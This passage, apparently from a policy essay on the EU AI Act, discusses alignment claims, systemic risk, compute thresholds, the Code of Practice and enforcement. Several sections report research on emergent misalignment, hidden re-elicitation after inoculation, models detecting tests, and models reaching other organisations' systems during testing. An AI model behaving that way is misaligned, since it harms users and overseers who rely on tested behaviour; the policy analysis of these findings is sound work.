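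This is a good reply to anyone who wants the law to guarantee trustworthiness, but the same argument would rule out many ordinary laws, which govern conduct that nobody can measure. A trustee, for example, must act in the beneficiaries' interests, and a court can judge from letters and accounts whether she did. The law needs evidence, which doesn't have to be a measurement. An authority could easily collect evidence about how quickly a company tells customers of a fault.

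The reply also does not justify the part of the Act that Laux and colleagues criticise most. Acceptability is no more measurable than trustworthiness, since nobody can determine from data which error rate is tolerable.

### What regulators mean by alignment

The word "alignment" is much less prominent in the AI Act. Recital 110 lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's 2025 code of practice for providers of such models treats misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate tendencies a model may have. Neither text sets a level of alignment a model must reach. The ranking tool's provider has no duty described as alignment, and its closest duty is to state the tool's intended purpose.

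A regulator worried about control wants a model to stop when someone tells it to, but researchers often use "alignment" to mean something more ambitious. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) defines value alignment as creating systems whose specification is sufficient to learn the structure of human values. A system aligned in this sense would also have to learn what people care about.

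Intent and values can conflict. If a recruiter tells a hiring agent to reject everyone over 50 and it obeys, it is aligned with her intent but not with EU equality law. If it refuses, it may be aligned with its developer's intent. Calling a system "aligned" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is aligned with.

Even then, a company that calls its system aligned makes three assumptions:

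- someone can state the target, meaning the intent or values that the system should follow
- the system's behaviour matches the target in tests
- the match carries over to situations outside the tests, and to later versions of the system

Tests of whether a model's behaviour matches a target have the same limits as tests of accuracy, and they are harder to rely on because recent models often detect when they are being tested. The other two assumptions have separate problems.

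### Stating the target

Dobbe and colleagues argue that criteria for safe AI are vague and contested, and that mathematics alone cannot fix this. They distinguish two reasons a system may lack a clear target. In normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it. In normative indeterminacy, people have not agreed on a standard for the system to learn.

The ranking tool could face both. The supermarket chain's managers may all prefer applicants who can work weekends but never have written this down, and the software company can discover the preference from past decisions. But the managers may never have considered whether to favour people who have been out of work for a long time. Past decisions will still contain some pattern, perhaps because busy recruiters skipped those applications, and a tool that learned it would apply it as if the managers had chosen it.

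Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for a choice between options that differ greatly in kind, with neither better overall. The managers may face such a choice between hiring the applicant most likely to stay and hiring the one who most needs the job, and more data would not help them decide. Dobbe and colleagues add that the choice becomes political when several groups are involved, because those groups differ in their interests and power.

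Dobbe and colleagues draw on systems engineering, where safety depends on how people, machines and procedures interact. A description of the ranking tool's goals therefore cannot fully describe its safety, because the tool's effects also depend on how recruiters use it.

The proposed remedy is to give the people affected influence over the design throughout the system's life, so that safety issues "can be exhaustively addressed". "Exhaustively" seems too hopeful, because applicants cannot report harms that nobody has thought of, and they might still disagree with the employers after being consulted.

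Vagueness also matters less in clear cases. People argue about how a hiring tool should treat long-term unemployment, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should encourage someone to overdose. A developer can therefore show that a model is badly misaligned without a full account of human values.

### Training on one task, behaviour on another

In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally found a clear case of this kind, which they reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

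The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for enslaving humans. The original model almost never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand, the modified model's rate was about 6%.

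In a comparison experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write equally flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, which apparently also depended on whether the code was written to help a teacher or to deceive a customer.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that a claim of alignment about one version of a model holds for the next. If the software company fine-tunes a language model to rank applicants, the original developer's safety test results may no longer apply to it. Testing the new version only on rankings would miss a change in how it answers applicants' questions.

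Later work has made the finding look less general. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 models with downloadable weights. Only two became consistently misaligned across repeated runs, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect also varies across questions. Using the model's internal activity before the narrow training, they could partly predict which questions would get bad answers, which suggests that developers may learn to anticipate some of these changes.

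*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its experiments at first suggested that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This makes the original effect look less stable, but it is hardly reassuring about alignment, because few developers would expect the length of their examples to determine whether a safety fix seems to work.

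Developers have tried to prevent the problem, and the evidence on these attempts concerns new situations rather than new versions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested three methods: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on good examples afterwards, and "inoculation prompting", where the developer adds an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then removes it before use. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it generally.

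All three methods could make a model look aligned in standard tests, but the model became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training data or, after inoculation, the removed instruction. The methods are still worth using because they reduced misalignment overall. However, the remaining misalignment appeared only in contexts that standard tests did not include, and the inoculation experiments showed that testers may find it difficult to list these contexts in advance. Some of the prompts that triggered misaligned behaviour were entirely harmless.

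Testers may be able to search for such prompts more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal state on different prompts with its state under the inoculation instruction. Prompts that produced a more similar state brought back more of the bad behaviour. A developer could use this to choose which prompts to test first if it knows what instruction or data caused the problem. The supermarket chain, which buys a finished tool, usually won't know this.

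### What the words add

Much of what "trustworthy" means beyond a list of measured properties is about how the provider behaves. The supermarket chain can add measures of that behaviour to its list: how often customers discovered a fault before the provider did, how long the provider took to warn them, and whether it published unfavourable results. A new provider has no such record, even if its product is called trustworthy.

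A company that calls a model aligned is predicting that it will behave well in situations nobody has tested, which goes beyond recording that it refused, say, 500 harmful requests in a test. Such a prediction may have some basis. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, many kinds of behaviour changed together, and Zhang and colleagues found considerable overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. A model's good behaviour in different areas might be connected too.

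Desai and colleagues found only weak agreement between many safety benchmarks, which suggests that alignment is not a single property, since tests of a single property should mostly agree. A buyer would therefore learn less from a claim that a model is aligned than from a narrower one, such as that the model followed a published set of rules in 98% of 5,000 test conversations and that nobody has fine-tuned it since.

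## Systemic risk in general-purpose models

The ranking tool is in the AI Act's high-risk class because employers use it to choose between applicants. But the software company may build it on a language model that another company trained for no particular use. The same model may write bedtime stories, search a bank's software for security flaws and help plan a chemistry experiment. A law that classifies by use would have to put this model in several classes, and the model's developer would not know most of the uses when training began.

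The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the negotiations. The legislators added a chapter that applies to these models whatever their eventual use. All providers must write technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

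### What makes a risk systemic

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) breaks the Act's definition of systemic risk into three parts. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

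The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. Carey points out that systemic risk in finance arises from links within the financial system, whereas the Act also counts a model's effects on society, such as damage to democracy. He adds that economists could study the 2008 crisis, while the systemic risks of AI were still speculative in 2025. They are somewhat less speculative now. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reached other organisations' systems during tests.

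The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, instead of listing them. Because this definition is relative, an unchanged model's capabilities can stop counting as high-impact when someone releases a better model.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the class of models with systemic risk will change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. This makes sense for some dangers. A model that can find security flaws in banks' systems is less of a threat to them once they have had two years to fix those flaws. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains just as helpful for that purpose after a better model is released.

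Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if suitable tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Both routes require detailed knowledge of the model, so *Article 51* also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

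### The compute threshold

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The Act's threshold refers to the total number of these operations used in training, including later fine-tuning, although Carey describes it as a rate, in operations per second.

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

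Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

This model is just over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If it had been trained on 16 trillion tokens, it would have taken 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and stayed below the threshold, though nobody would expect one version to be much more dangerous than the other. A company with 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second can reach the threshold in about 29 days. In 2024, the Commission estimated that such a training run would cost tens of millions of euros.

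The training-computation threshold has advantages. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross the line, and an authority can check the company's figure against the number of chips and the length of the training run. Neither needs a reliable test for dangerous capabilities, and such a test may not exist. More training computation has also usually meant a more capable model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) found that the threshold covered every leading model at the time.

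Under a recital in *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and its systemic risk, but computation predicts risk less well than it predicts capabilities. An authority cannot learn from it what safeguards the model has, which tools it can use or who has access to it. In Carey's example, a smaller model that controls critical infrastructure could be more dangerous than a larger one that does not.

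Training computation can also be a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training methods also improve. If they halve the computation needed each year, then after two years a company can match a model trained at the threshold with a quarter of the operations. As Carey notes, developers can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which the threshold does not count.

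The opposite error is also likely. Carey cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training computation of leading models grows four to five times a year. At four times a year, the leading models will use 16 times as much computation after two years, and a model at the threshold will be far behind them. Carey puts the number of models above the threshold in 2025 at about 25, all from private companies. At that rate of growth, the number is almost certainly much higher now. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the official text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

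Either error can be corrected. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. But both corrections require knowledge of the model's capabilities, and the threshold is useful because it classifies models without that knowledge.

The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a count of the operations used to train a model measures neither. The count is more useful as a sign of where people are likely to lack knowledge. Nobody has much experience with a model that took more computation to train than almost any before it, which is a good reason to examine it closely.

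### Carey's criticism, checked against the final Code

Carey argues that by relying on systemic risk, the Act makes uncertainty a lasting part of the law instead of resolving it. He wants general-purpose models to be regulated but doubts that this concept is an adequate basis for doing so. Part of his argument concerns drafts of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties. Samwald, Bengio and seven other chairs and vice-chairs led the work on the final Code, which appeared in July 2025 and addresses some of his points.

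Carey objects that the law's test for new models is a comparison with old ones. The threshold is based on models from a few years ago, and any change to it will come after the technology has moved on. He compares this to EU rules on fishing nets, which let small fish escape to protect stocks. Scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish instead was wise, because it could weaken the stock genetically, but by then the earlier theory was already part of the law.

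This is a fair criticism of how models enter the class. Carey goes too far, though, in claiming that the threshold gives no certainty, because a provider can calculate whether a model will cross it before buying any chips. He also writes that the threshold is based on the assumption that models below it lack the potential for systemic risk, but the Commission's power to add such models to the class suggests otherwise.

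The final Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a provider whose model is in the class to define capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. These forecasts may be wrong, but making them requires the provider to think about the next model before it exists.

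Carey also objects that providers can largely decide what systemic risk means. The third draft put risks to fundamental rights on a list that providers could choose to consider, while other risks were compulsory. Carey expected providers to concentrate on harms they could quantify and model.

The final Code leaves them less freedom over the most dramatic risks. Every provider that signs it must assess four:

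- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers

For everything else, including discrimination and privacy, the provider must list possible risks and decide which are systemic. Carey's objection therefore still holds for many fundamental rights. If a model slightly underrates women and a thousand companies build hiring tools on it, the effect could be very large, but the provider decides whether to treat it as a systemic risk.

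Carey also finds a gap between models and systems. A model cannot do anything until someone builds it into a system, yet the duties on systemic risk apply only to the model's provider. Suppose a small firm builds a travel assistant on one of the most advanced models and gives it access to customers' email and bank accounts. Booking holidays is not a high-risk use, so the firm must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine but has no duty to assess systemic risk. The model's provider may not know that the assistant can make payments.

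The final Code narrows this gap. Providers must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build the model into. They must explain these assumptions to the AI Office and reassess the risks if the model's uses change materially. If they sell systems based on their own models, they must monitor those too. But the safety chapter still does not apply to the travel firm. Carey recognises that extending the duties to such firms could overburden small companies and, by spreading responsibility among many of them, make the risks harder to manage.

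Carey is right that the uncertainty remains, but this may not be a fault in the law. Nobody knew in 2024 what the models of 2026 would be able to do. A precise list of dangerous capabilities would have given companies more legal certainty, but it would probably have left out some that matter most.

### Safety margins

The Code's chapter on safety and security addresses uncertainty more explicitly than Article 9, which governs high-risk systems. A provider must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it decides that the risk is acceptable. The provider must include a safety margin in this decision, and the margin has to "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The Code's examples are the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out everything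 it can do, and people getting round its safeguards.

Suppose a provider tests its new model on 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 48. The provider had already decided that any model that solves 60 needs much stronger safeguards. With a margin of 10 tasks, the stricter tier begins at 50, so the provider can release the model as it is. With a margin of 15, the tier begins at 45, so the provider has to add safeguards first.

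The provider could base its margin on experience. If outside testers usually get its models to solve 8 more tasks than its own staff do, and new tools usually add another 5 within six months, it might reasonably choose a margin of 13. The tier would then begin at 47, so the model would need the safeguards. But the provider could also reasonably argue that it will test the model again before adding any tools, so a margin of 8 is enough and the model needs no additional safeguards.

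The provider chooses the safety margin, and nobody outside the company has to approve it before release. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no minimum. The provider must justify its criteria and describe the margin in a report to the AI Office, which can challenge them. However, the Office may not receive this report until the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has an interim report and considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

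A company can meet the Code by assigning the monitoring of systemic risk to a senior manager who is not also in charge of research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing these responsibilities. Separating the roles should help, but the manager still works for a company that wants to release the model.

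The Code also lets providers choose how to express risk. They can give a full probability distribution, which would distinguish a well-measured 1% from a guess of 1%, or they can just call a risk "moderate", which shows very little about how much they know.

A safety margin only covers errors in what the provider has thought to measure. Adding 15 tasks to a hacking score does nothing about a danger unrelated to hacking. To find dangers the provider has not anticipated, the Code requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for "unexpected behaviours" without a fixed list of tasks. It also refers to the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, but it leaves the provider to decide how much caution that requires.

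### Repeated tests and outside evaluators

A provider must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. It must do a full assessment before release and again if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally update its report to the AI Office at least every six months.

The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's argument for accepting the risk would fail. For example, the provider might write that the argument depends on the model having no internet access. If a customer later connects the model to the internet, both the provider and the AI Office know that the old assessment is out of date. Article 13 has no comparable duty for the ranking tool, though one would be just as useful there.

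After release, the provider must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version lets them distinguish a model that cannot do something dangerous from one that only refuses to. The provider normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days. If no outside evaluator took part in the tests before release, the provider has to explain which of the Code's exceptions applied.

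One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It applies if the provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks apart from negligible increases, and the provider knows of no differences that would make it more dangerous. This avoids needless repetition, but the provider relies on benchmarks and known differences to decide that a model needs no closer look. The earlier model may never have had a full assessment, because any model released before the Code can serve as the comparison if the provider knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

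The provider also selects its outside evaluators. The AI Office is developing a way to score them on qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade such evaluators, what they should be able to see, and when a company may redact their findings. These questions also matter for the safety margin. In the hacking example, the provider could justify its margin only because outside testers had shown how much its own staff usually missed.

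### Results that nobody can compare

The AI Office cannot yet compare providers' margins for biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If all providers used the same tests, the AI Office could compare their margins and ask why one company's was half the size of another's.

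Suppose one provider reports that beginners planned a laboratory procedure 30% better with its model than with a search engine. Another reports that its model answered 80% of a set of biology questions correctly. The AI Office can't tell from these figures which model would be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon, or which provider has been more cautious.

GovAI also found that evaluations mostly cover the public version of a model. They less consistently cover "trusted access" programmes, which could change how much biological risk the model poses. For example, if vetted scientists get a version with fewer safeguards, testing the public version may reveal little about what a dishonest scientist could do with the less restricted one.

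GovAI recommends that providers report in a standard format how much a model helps people with dangerous biological tasks, and that they link each level of capability to a specific response. Providers might train their models to do badly on a fixed set of questions, but this is less of a problem with a standard format than with a standard test, because the format can let the tasks change. It could specify only the baseline for comparison, such as people using a search engine, and how providers report uncertainty. A provider could still choose tasks that its model is bad at, so the AI Office would also need to see the tasks.

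### Why the Code is not a harmonised standard

A provider that follows the Code does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard:

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the drafting | Independent experts, with providers and others taking part | Committees of the European standards bodies |
| Legal effect | Helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but is not "conclusive evidence" of it | Authorities presume compliance with the duties the standard covers |
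| How long providers can rely on it | Until a harmonised standard is published | Until the Commission withdraws or replaces the reference |
| What "state of the art" means | The forefront of research and practice | In the draft on risk management, generally accepted good practice |

Article 55, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, also lets a provider opt out of the Code if it convinces the Commission that it meets its obligations in another adequate way.

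The Code's weaker legal effect is probably an advantage while nobody knows how large a safety margin should be. If a harmonised standard set a margin of 10 tasks that proved too small, the AI Office would have to overcome a legal presumption before acting against a provider that used that margin. Under the Code, the Office can simply argue that 10 was not appropriate. But a provider can follow the Code carefully and still not know whether the Office will accept its margin.

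The draft standard's state of the art can decline along with companies' practice (last row of the table). The Code's definition goes beyond "best practice", so in principle it would not decline in this way. But the AI Office has to know the research well enough to notice when companies have fallen behind it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

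The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to a report that Soares cites. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be more useful than any questionnaire when staff know about a problem that their company's reports leave out.

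*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The enforcement made public so far has mostly consisted of questions. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked the most advanced providers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and whether models run in environments that they cannot escape. This is a sensible place to start, because an authority can inspect a test environment without first estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

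Whether the Office's powers cover these incidents is disputed, because the models were still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code, though voluntary, supports this reading, since its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks during development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models.

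The compute threshold does not help here either, because a model can cross 10²⁵ operations months before anyone sells it. The model may be most dangerous during that period, when its developer has not finished testing it or adding safeguards. If the Office can act only after release, a recall will come too late for an accident during that period. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is now using another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

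## The argument that uncertainty is not fully governable

A regulator can cut off a model's internet access without knowing what the model might do online. Most of the AI Act's instruments need more knowledge than that. Some critics conclude that part of the danger lies beyond these instruments, and that the law gives people the opposite impression. Their arguments differ in detail but start from three premises:

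1. Risk-based instruments act on harms that someone has identified in advance.
2. Nobody can identify some serious harms from AI in advance, because they arise from how people use systems, how systems interact and how both change.
3. Standards and disclosure pass on only what someone has identified.

It follows that some uncertainty stays outside these instruments. A further premise leads to a second conclusion:

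4. Compliance signals to buyers and the public that this uncertainty is under control.

If so, the instruments mislead people about how much anyone controls.

The first conclusion is probably true, but it is hardly an objection to the AI Act, because it holds for most regulation. Builders once used asbestos to protect people from fire, and fire regulations could not address the material's dangers before regulators knew about them. Few people would conclude that fire regulations are pointless. The conclusion also applies mainly to ignorance. If a company can identify a harm but not its probability, it can still run tests or leave a safety margin.

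The second conclusion is more serious, because people with a false sense of safety may take less care than they would without the law. But it depends on premise 4, which is a claim about what people believe. Someone can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

### Post-normal science

Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* gives a legal version of the argument. Her framework comes from Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who developed it in the early 1990s, largely for environmental problems. They called a situation post-normal if "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". In normal policymaking, experts establish the facts and officials act on them.

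One problem behind the idea was the "zero-infinity" dilemma, in which a disaster is extremely unlikely but almost unlimited in scale. Suppose an accident could kill eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 if its probability is one in a million, but only 8 if it is one in a billion. No record of past accidents could show which probability is right, so the calculation mostly reflects someone's guess.

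Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted an "extended peer community" to judge scientific advice in such cases by how well it handles uncertainty. This community would consist of specialists and everyone with a stake in the issue.

Amodio thinks AI meets all four conditions. She argues that the Act recognises AI as unpredictable but then relies on categories, assessments and standards that assume people can know and control it. She is particularly worried about large companies' influence on standards. This adds to premise 3, because a standard may omit a harm if the people who knew about it had no part in the drafting.

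Amodio prefers the approach of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its Ethical Impact Assessment involves consulting affected people, and she values UNESCO's willingness to ask whether to deploy a system at all. This is a useful question, and Article 9 does not clearly require anyone to ask it. But one of her examples is a hiring algorithm that screens out people by race or gender, a familiar harm that the AI Act also covers. The method would look more convincing with an example of a harm that it identified and a conventional assessment missed.

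### Harm from complex systems

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) bases the argument on complex systems theory. A jet engine is complicated, but engineers with enough information can predict what it will do. In a complex system, the outcome depends on participants who keep adapting to each other. Paz thinks AI in real use is a complex system, so harm can come from interactions even if every part works as intended.

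For example, suppose a city has ten supermarkets that each shortlist 30% of applicants, and someone applies to all ten. If she has a 30% chance at each and the decisions are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all use the same ranking tool and it always gives her the same result, the probability is 70%, even though each supermarket still shortlists 30% of applicants.

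Paz also argues that companies adapt to rules in ways that move harm elsewhere. The software company might replace its ranking with search filters and market them as a way to organise files. Recruiters could then use the filters to build much the same ranking. Applicants would be no better off, even though more products would appear to comply.

This is plausible, but Paz argues from general properties of complex systems rather than from data on AI rules. The rules' effectiveness also depends on how much harm they shift elsewhere. If the high-risk duties prevented 100 unfair rejections and caused 40 elsewhere, they would still prevent 60 overall. Similarly, drivers slow down near speed cameras and speed up afterwards, yet cameras can still prevent crashes. Paz therefore goes too far in claiming that no refinement could make risk-based regulation effective for complex systems.

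One of Paz's remedies is to simulate a rule before adopting it. A simulation of the job market could reveal the 70% figure to people who had not expected it, but only if its designers let several employers buy the same tool, because it could not show the effects of anything they had left out.

### Howell's market-minded version

Howell, a regulation scholar at the US free-market think tank AEI, argues from similar premises but a very different political position. According to AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), managing a harm requires a theory of how it arises, a way to detect it, and an instrument that prevents or reduces it. The instrument must work, rarely give false alarms or miss real harms, and cost less than the harm it averts.

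Howell thinks that large language models fail the first of these tests. Developers cannot list everything people will use the models for, or explain why a model produces a particular output. At best, they manage harms they have already seen or can anticipate.

Amodio and Howell agree on much of the problem but recommend nearly opposite responses. Amodio finds only the Act's bans explicitly precautionary and wants more precaution, whereas Howell sees precaution throughout the Act and fears that it will block useful systems. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and recommends rules for specific uses, redress for victims, and insurance.

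In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell calls a count of 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023 an infinitesimal share of all uses. By Howell's own standard, though, the count is weak evidence, because if people cannot detect a harm they have not defined, it will not appear in the figures.

### Learning from failure

A defender of the Act can first challenge premise 1. Article 9 requires providers to repeat their risk assessment and evaluate risks they find through monitoring after sale. The instruments can therefore address harms that nobody identified before a system went on the market.

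The critics can repair the premise by dropping "in advance", since no instrument can target a harm before someone has noticed it. But the repaired premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that the instruments miss some harms for a time. The damage depends on how long this lasts and how many people use the system. If a flaw unfairly excludes one applicant in 1,000 and employers process a million applications a day, a three-month delay in noticing it means about 90,000 exclusions.

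Defenders can answer premise 2 by pointing to industries that became safer by learning from failures nobody had foreseen. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in flight. The manufacturer had tested the cabin but had not understood how repeated changes in pressure would weaken it. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until it split, and aircraft designers used the findings.

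The sedative thalidomide went on sale in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Governments responded by requiring stricter testing and improving systems for reporting side effects. Premise 2 was true of both products, but regulators could reduce similar harms later.

AI failures will be harder to learn from in some ways. A plane crash is obvious, and thalidomide caused defects so unusual that doctors noticed them. People harmed by the ranking tool look like any other rejected applicants. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it. But a software company can correct every copy overnight, and good logs preserve more detail than plane wreckage. An independent investigator with access to those logs might learn a lot, though EU law does not require such an investigation.

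Howell considers medicines easier to regulate because the people at risk are obviously those who take them. But thalidomide's worst effects were on children whose mothers had taken it, so medicines regulators also had to learn who could be harmed.

Premise 3 is too broad. A provider's instructions contain only what the provider knows, but logs and mileage records may contain patterns that nobody has noticed yet. For example, an outside analyst could discover from a ranking tool's logs that it gives low scores to people with gaps in their work history, even if the company never thought to check. The premise holds fairly well for standards and instructions, but much less well for raw data that outsiders can examine.

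### Whether compliance misleads people

Premise 4 most needs evidence. Paz argues that audits, certificates and documentation create "a false sense of control", but provides no measurements of this effect.

Pethokoukis and Howell discuss a similar worry. Howell's example is the rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of early cars. Those who wrote the rule were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. In Howell's account, pedestrians learned to watch for the man instead of judging the car, so they were unprepared for fast cars once he was gone. A safety measure could teach people the wrong habit in this way, but Howell gives no accident figures to show that this one did.

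The CE mark has been misleading before. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with the mark to hundreds of thousands of women. In 2010, inspectors found that it had been using industrial silicone instead of medical gel, although a notified body had approved its quality system. Patients and surgeons had good reason to take the mark as assurance that the implants were safe, but the company had deceived its assessor. The case shows that the mark can be misleading when a company is dishonest, but a provider that doesn't know about a flaw is in a different position.

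Other evidence suggests that people may not pay much attention to such signals. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a fair model no more often than a biased one that came with a warning. If an explicit warning has so little effect, a CE mark may not have much either, though people may respond differently to an approval than to a warning.

Researchers could test premise 4 by giving two groups of recruiters the same ranking tool, telling only one group that it has a CE mark, and counting how many low-ranked applications each group reads. They could also ask the recruiters what they think the mark means. If the group told about the mark read fewer of these applications and believed that an outside inspector had checked the tool, the premise would have strong support.

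The examples of the flag, the implants and the recruiters are not enough to establish the premise, so the second conclusion is only a reasonable suspicion. If it is correct, a provider could easily remedy part of the problem by stating next to the mark that it assessed its own product and listing what the assessment did not cover.

### The bans added in 2026

Legislators can also respond to new harms by amending the Act's lists. The bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material were the first real test of this.

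The immediate cause was Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. According to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks*, images of people digitally undressed by Grok without their consent spread particularly around New Year's Eve 2025. Eunews reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images in eleven days, or about 190 a minute. The estimate also includes 20,000 artificial depictions of child sexual abuse.

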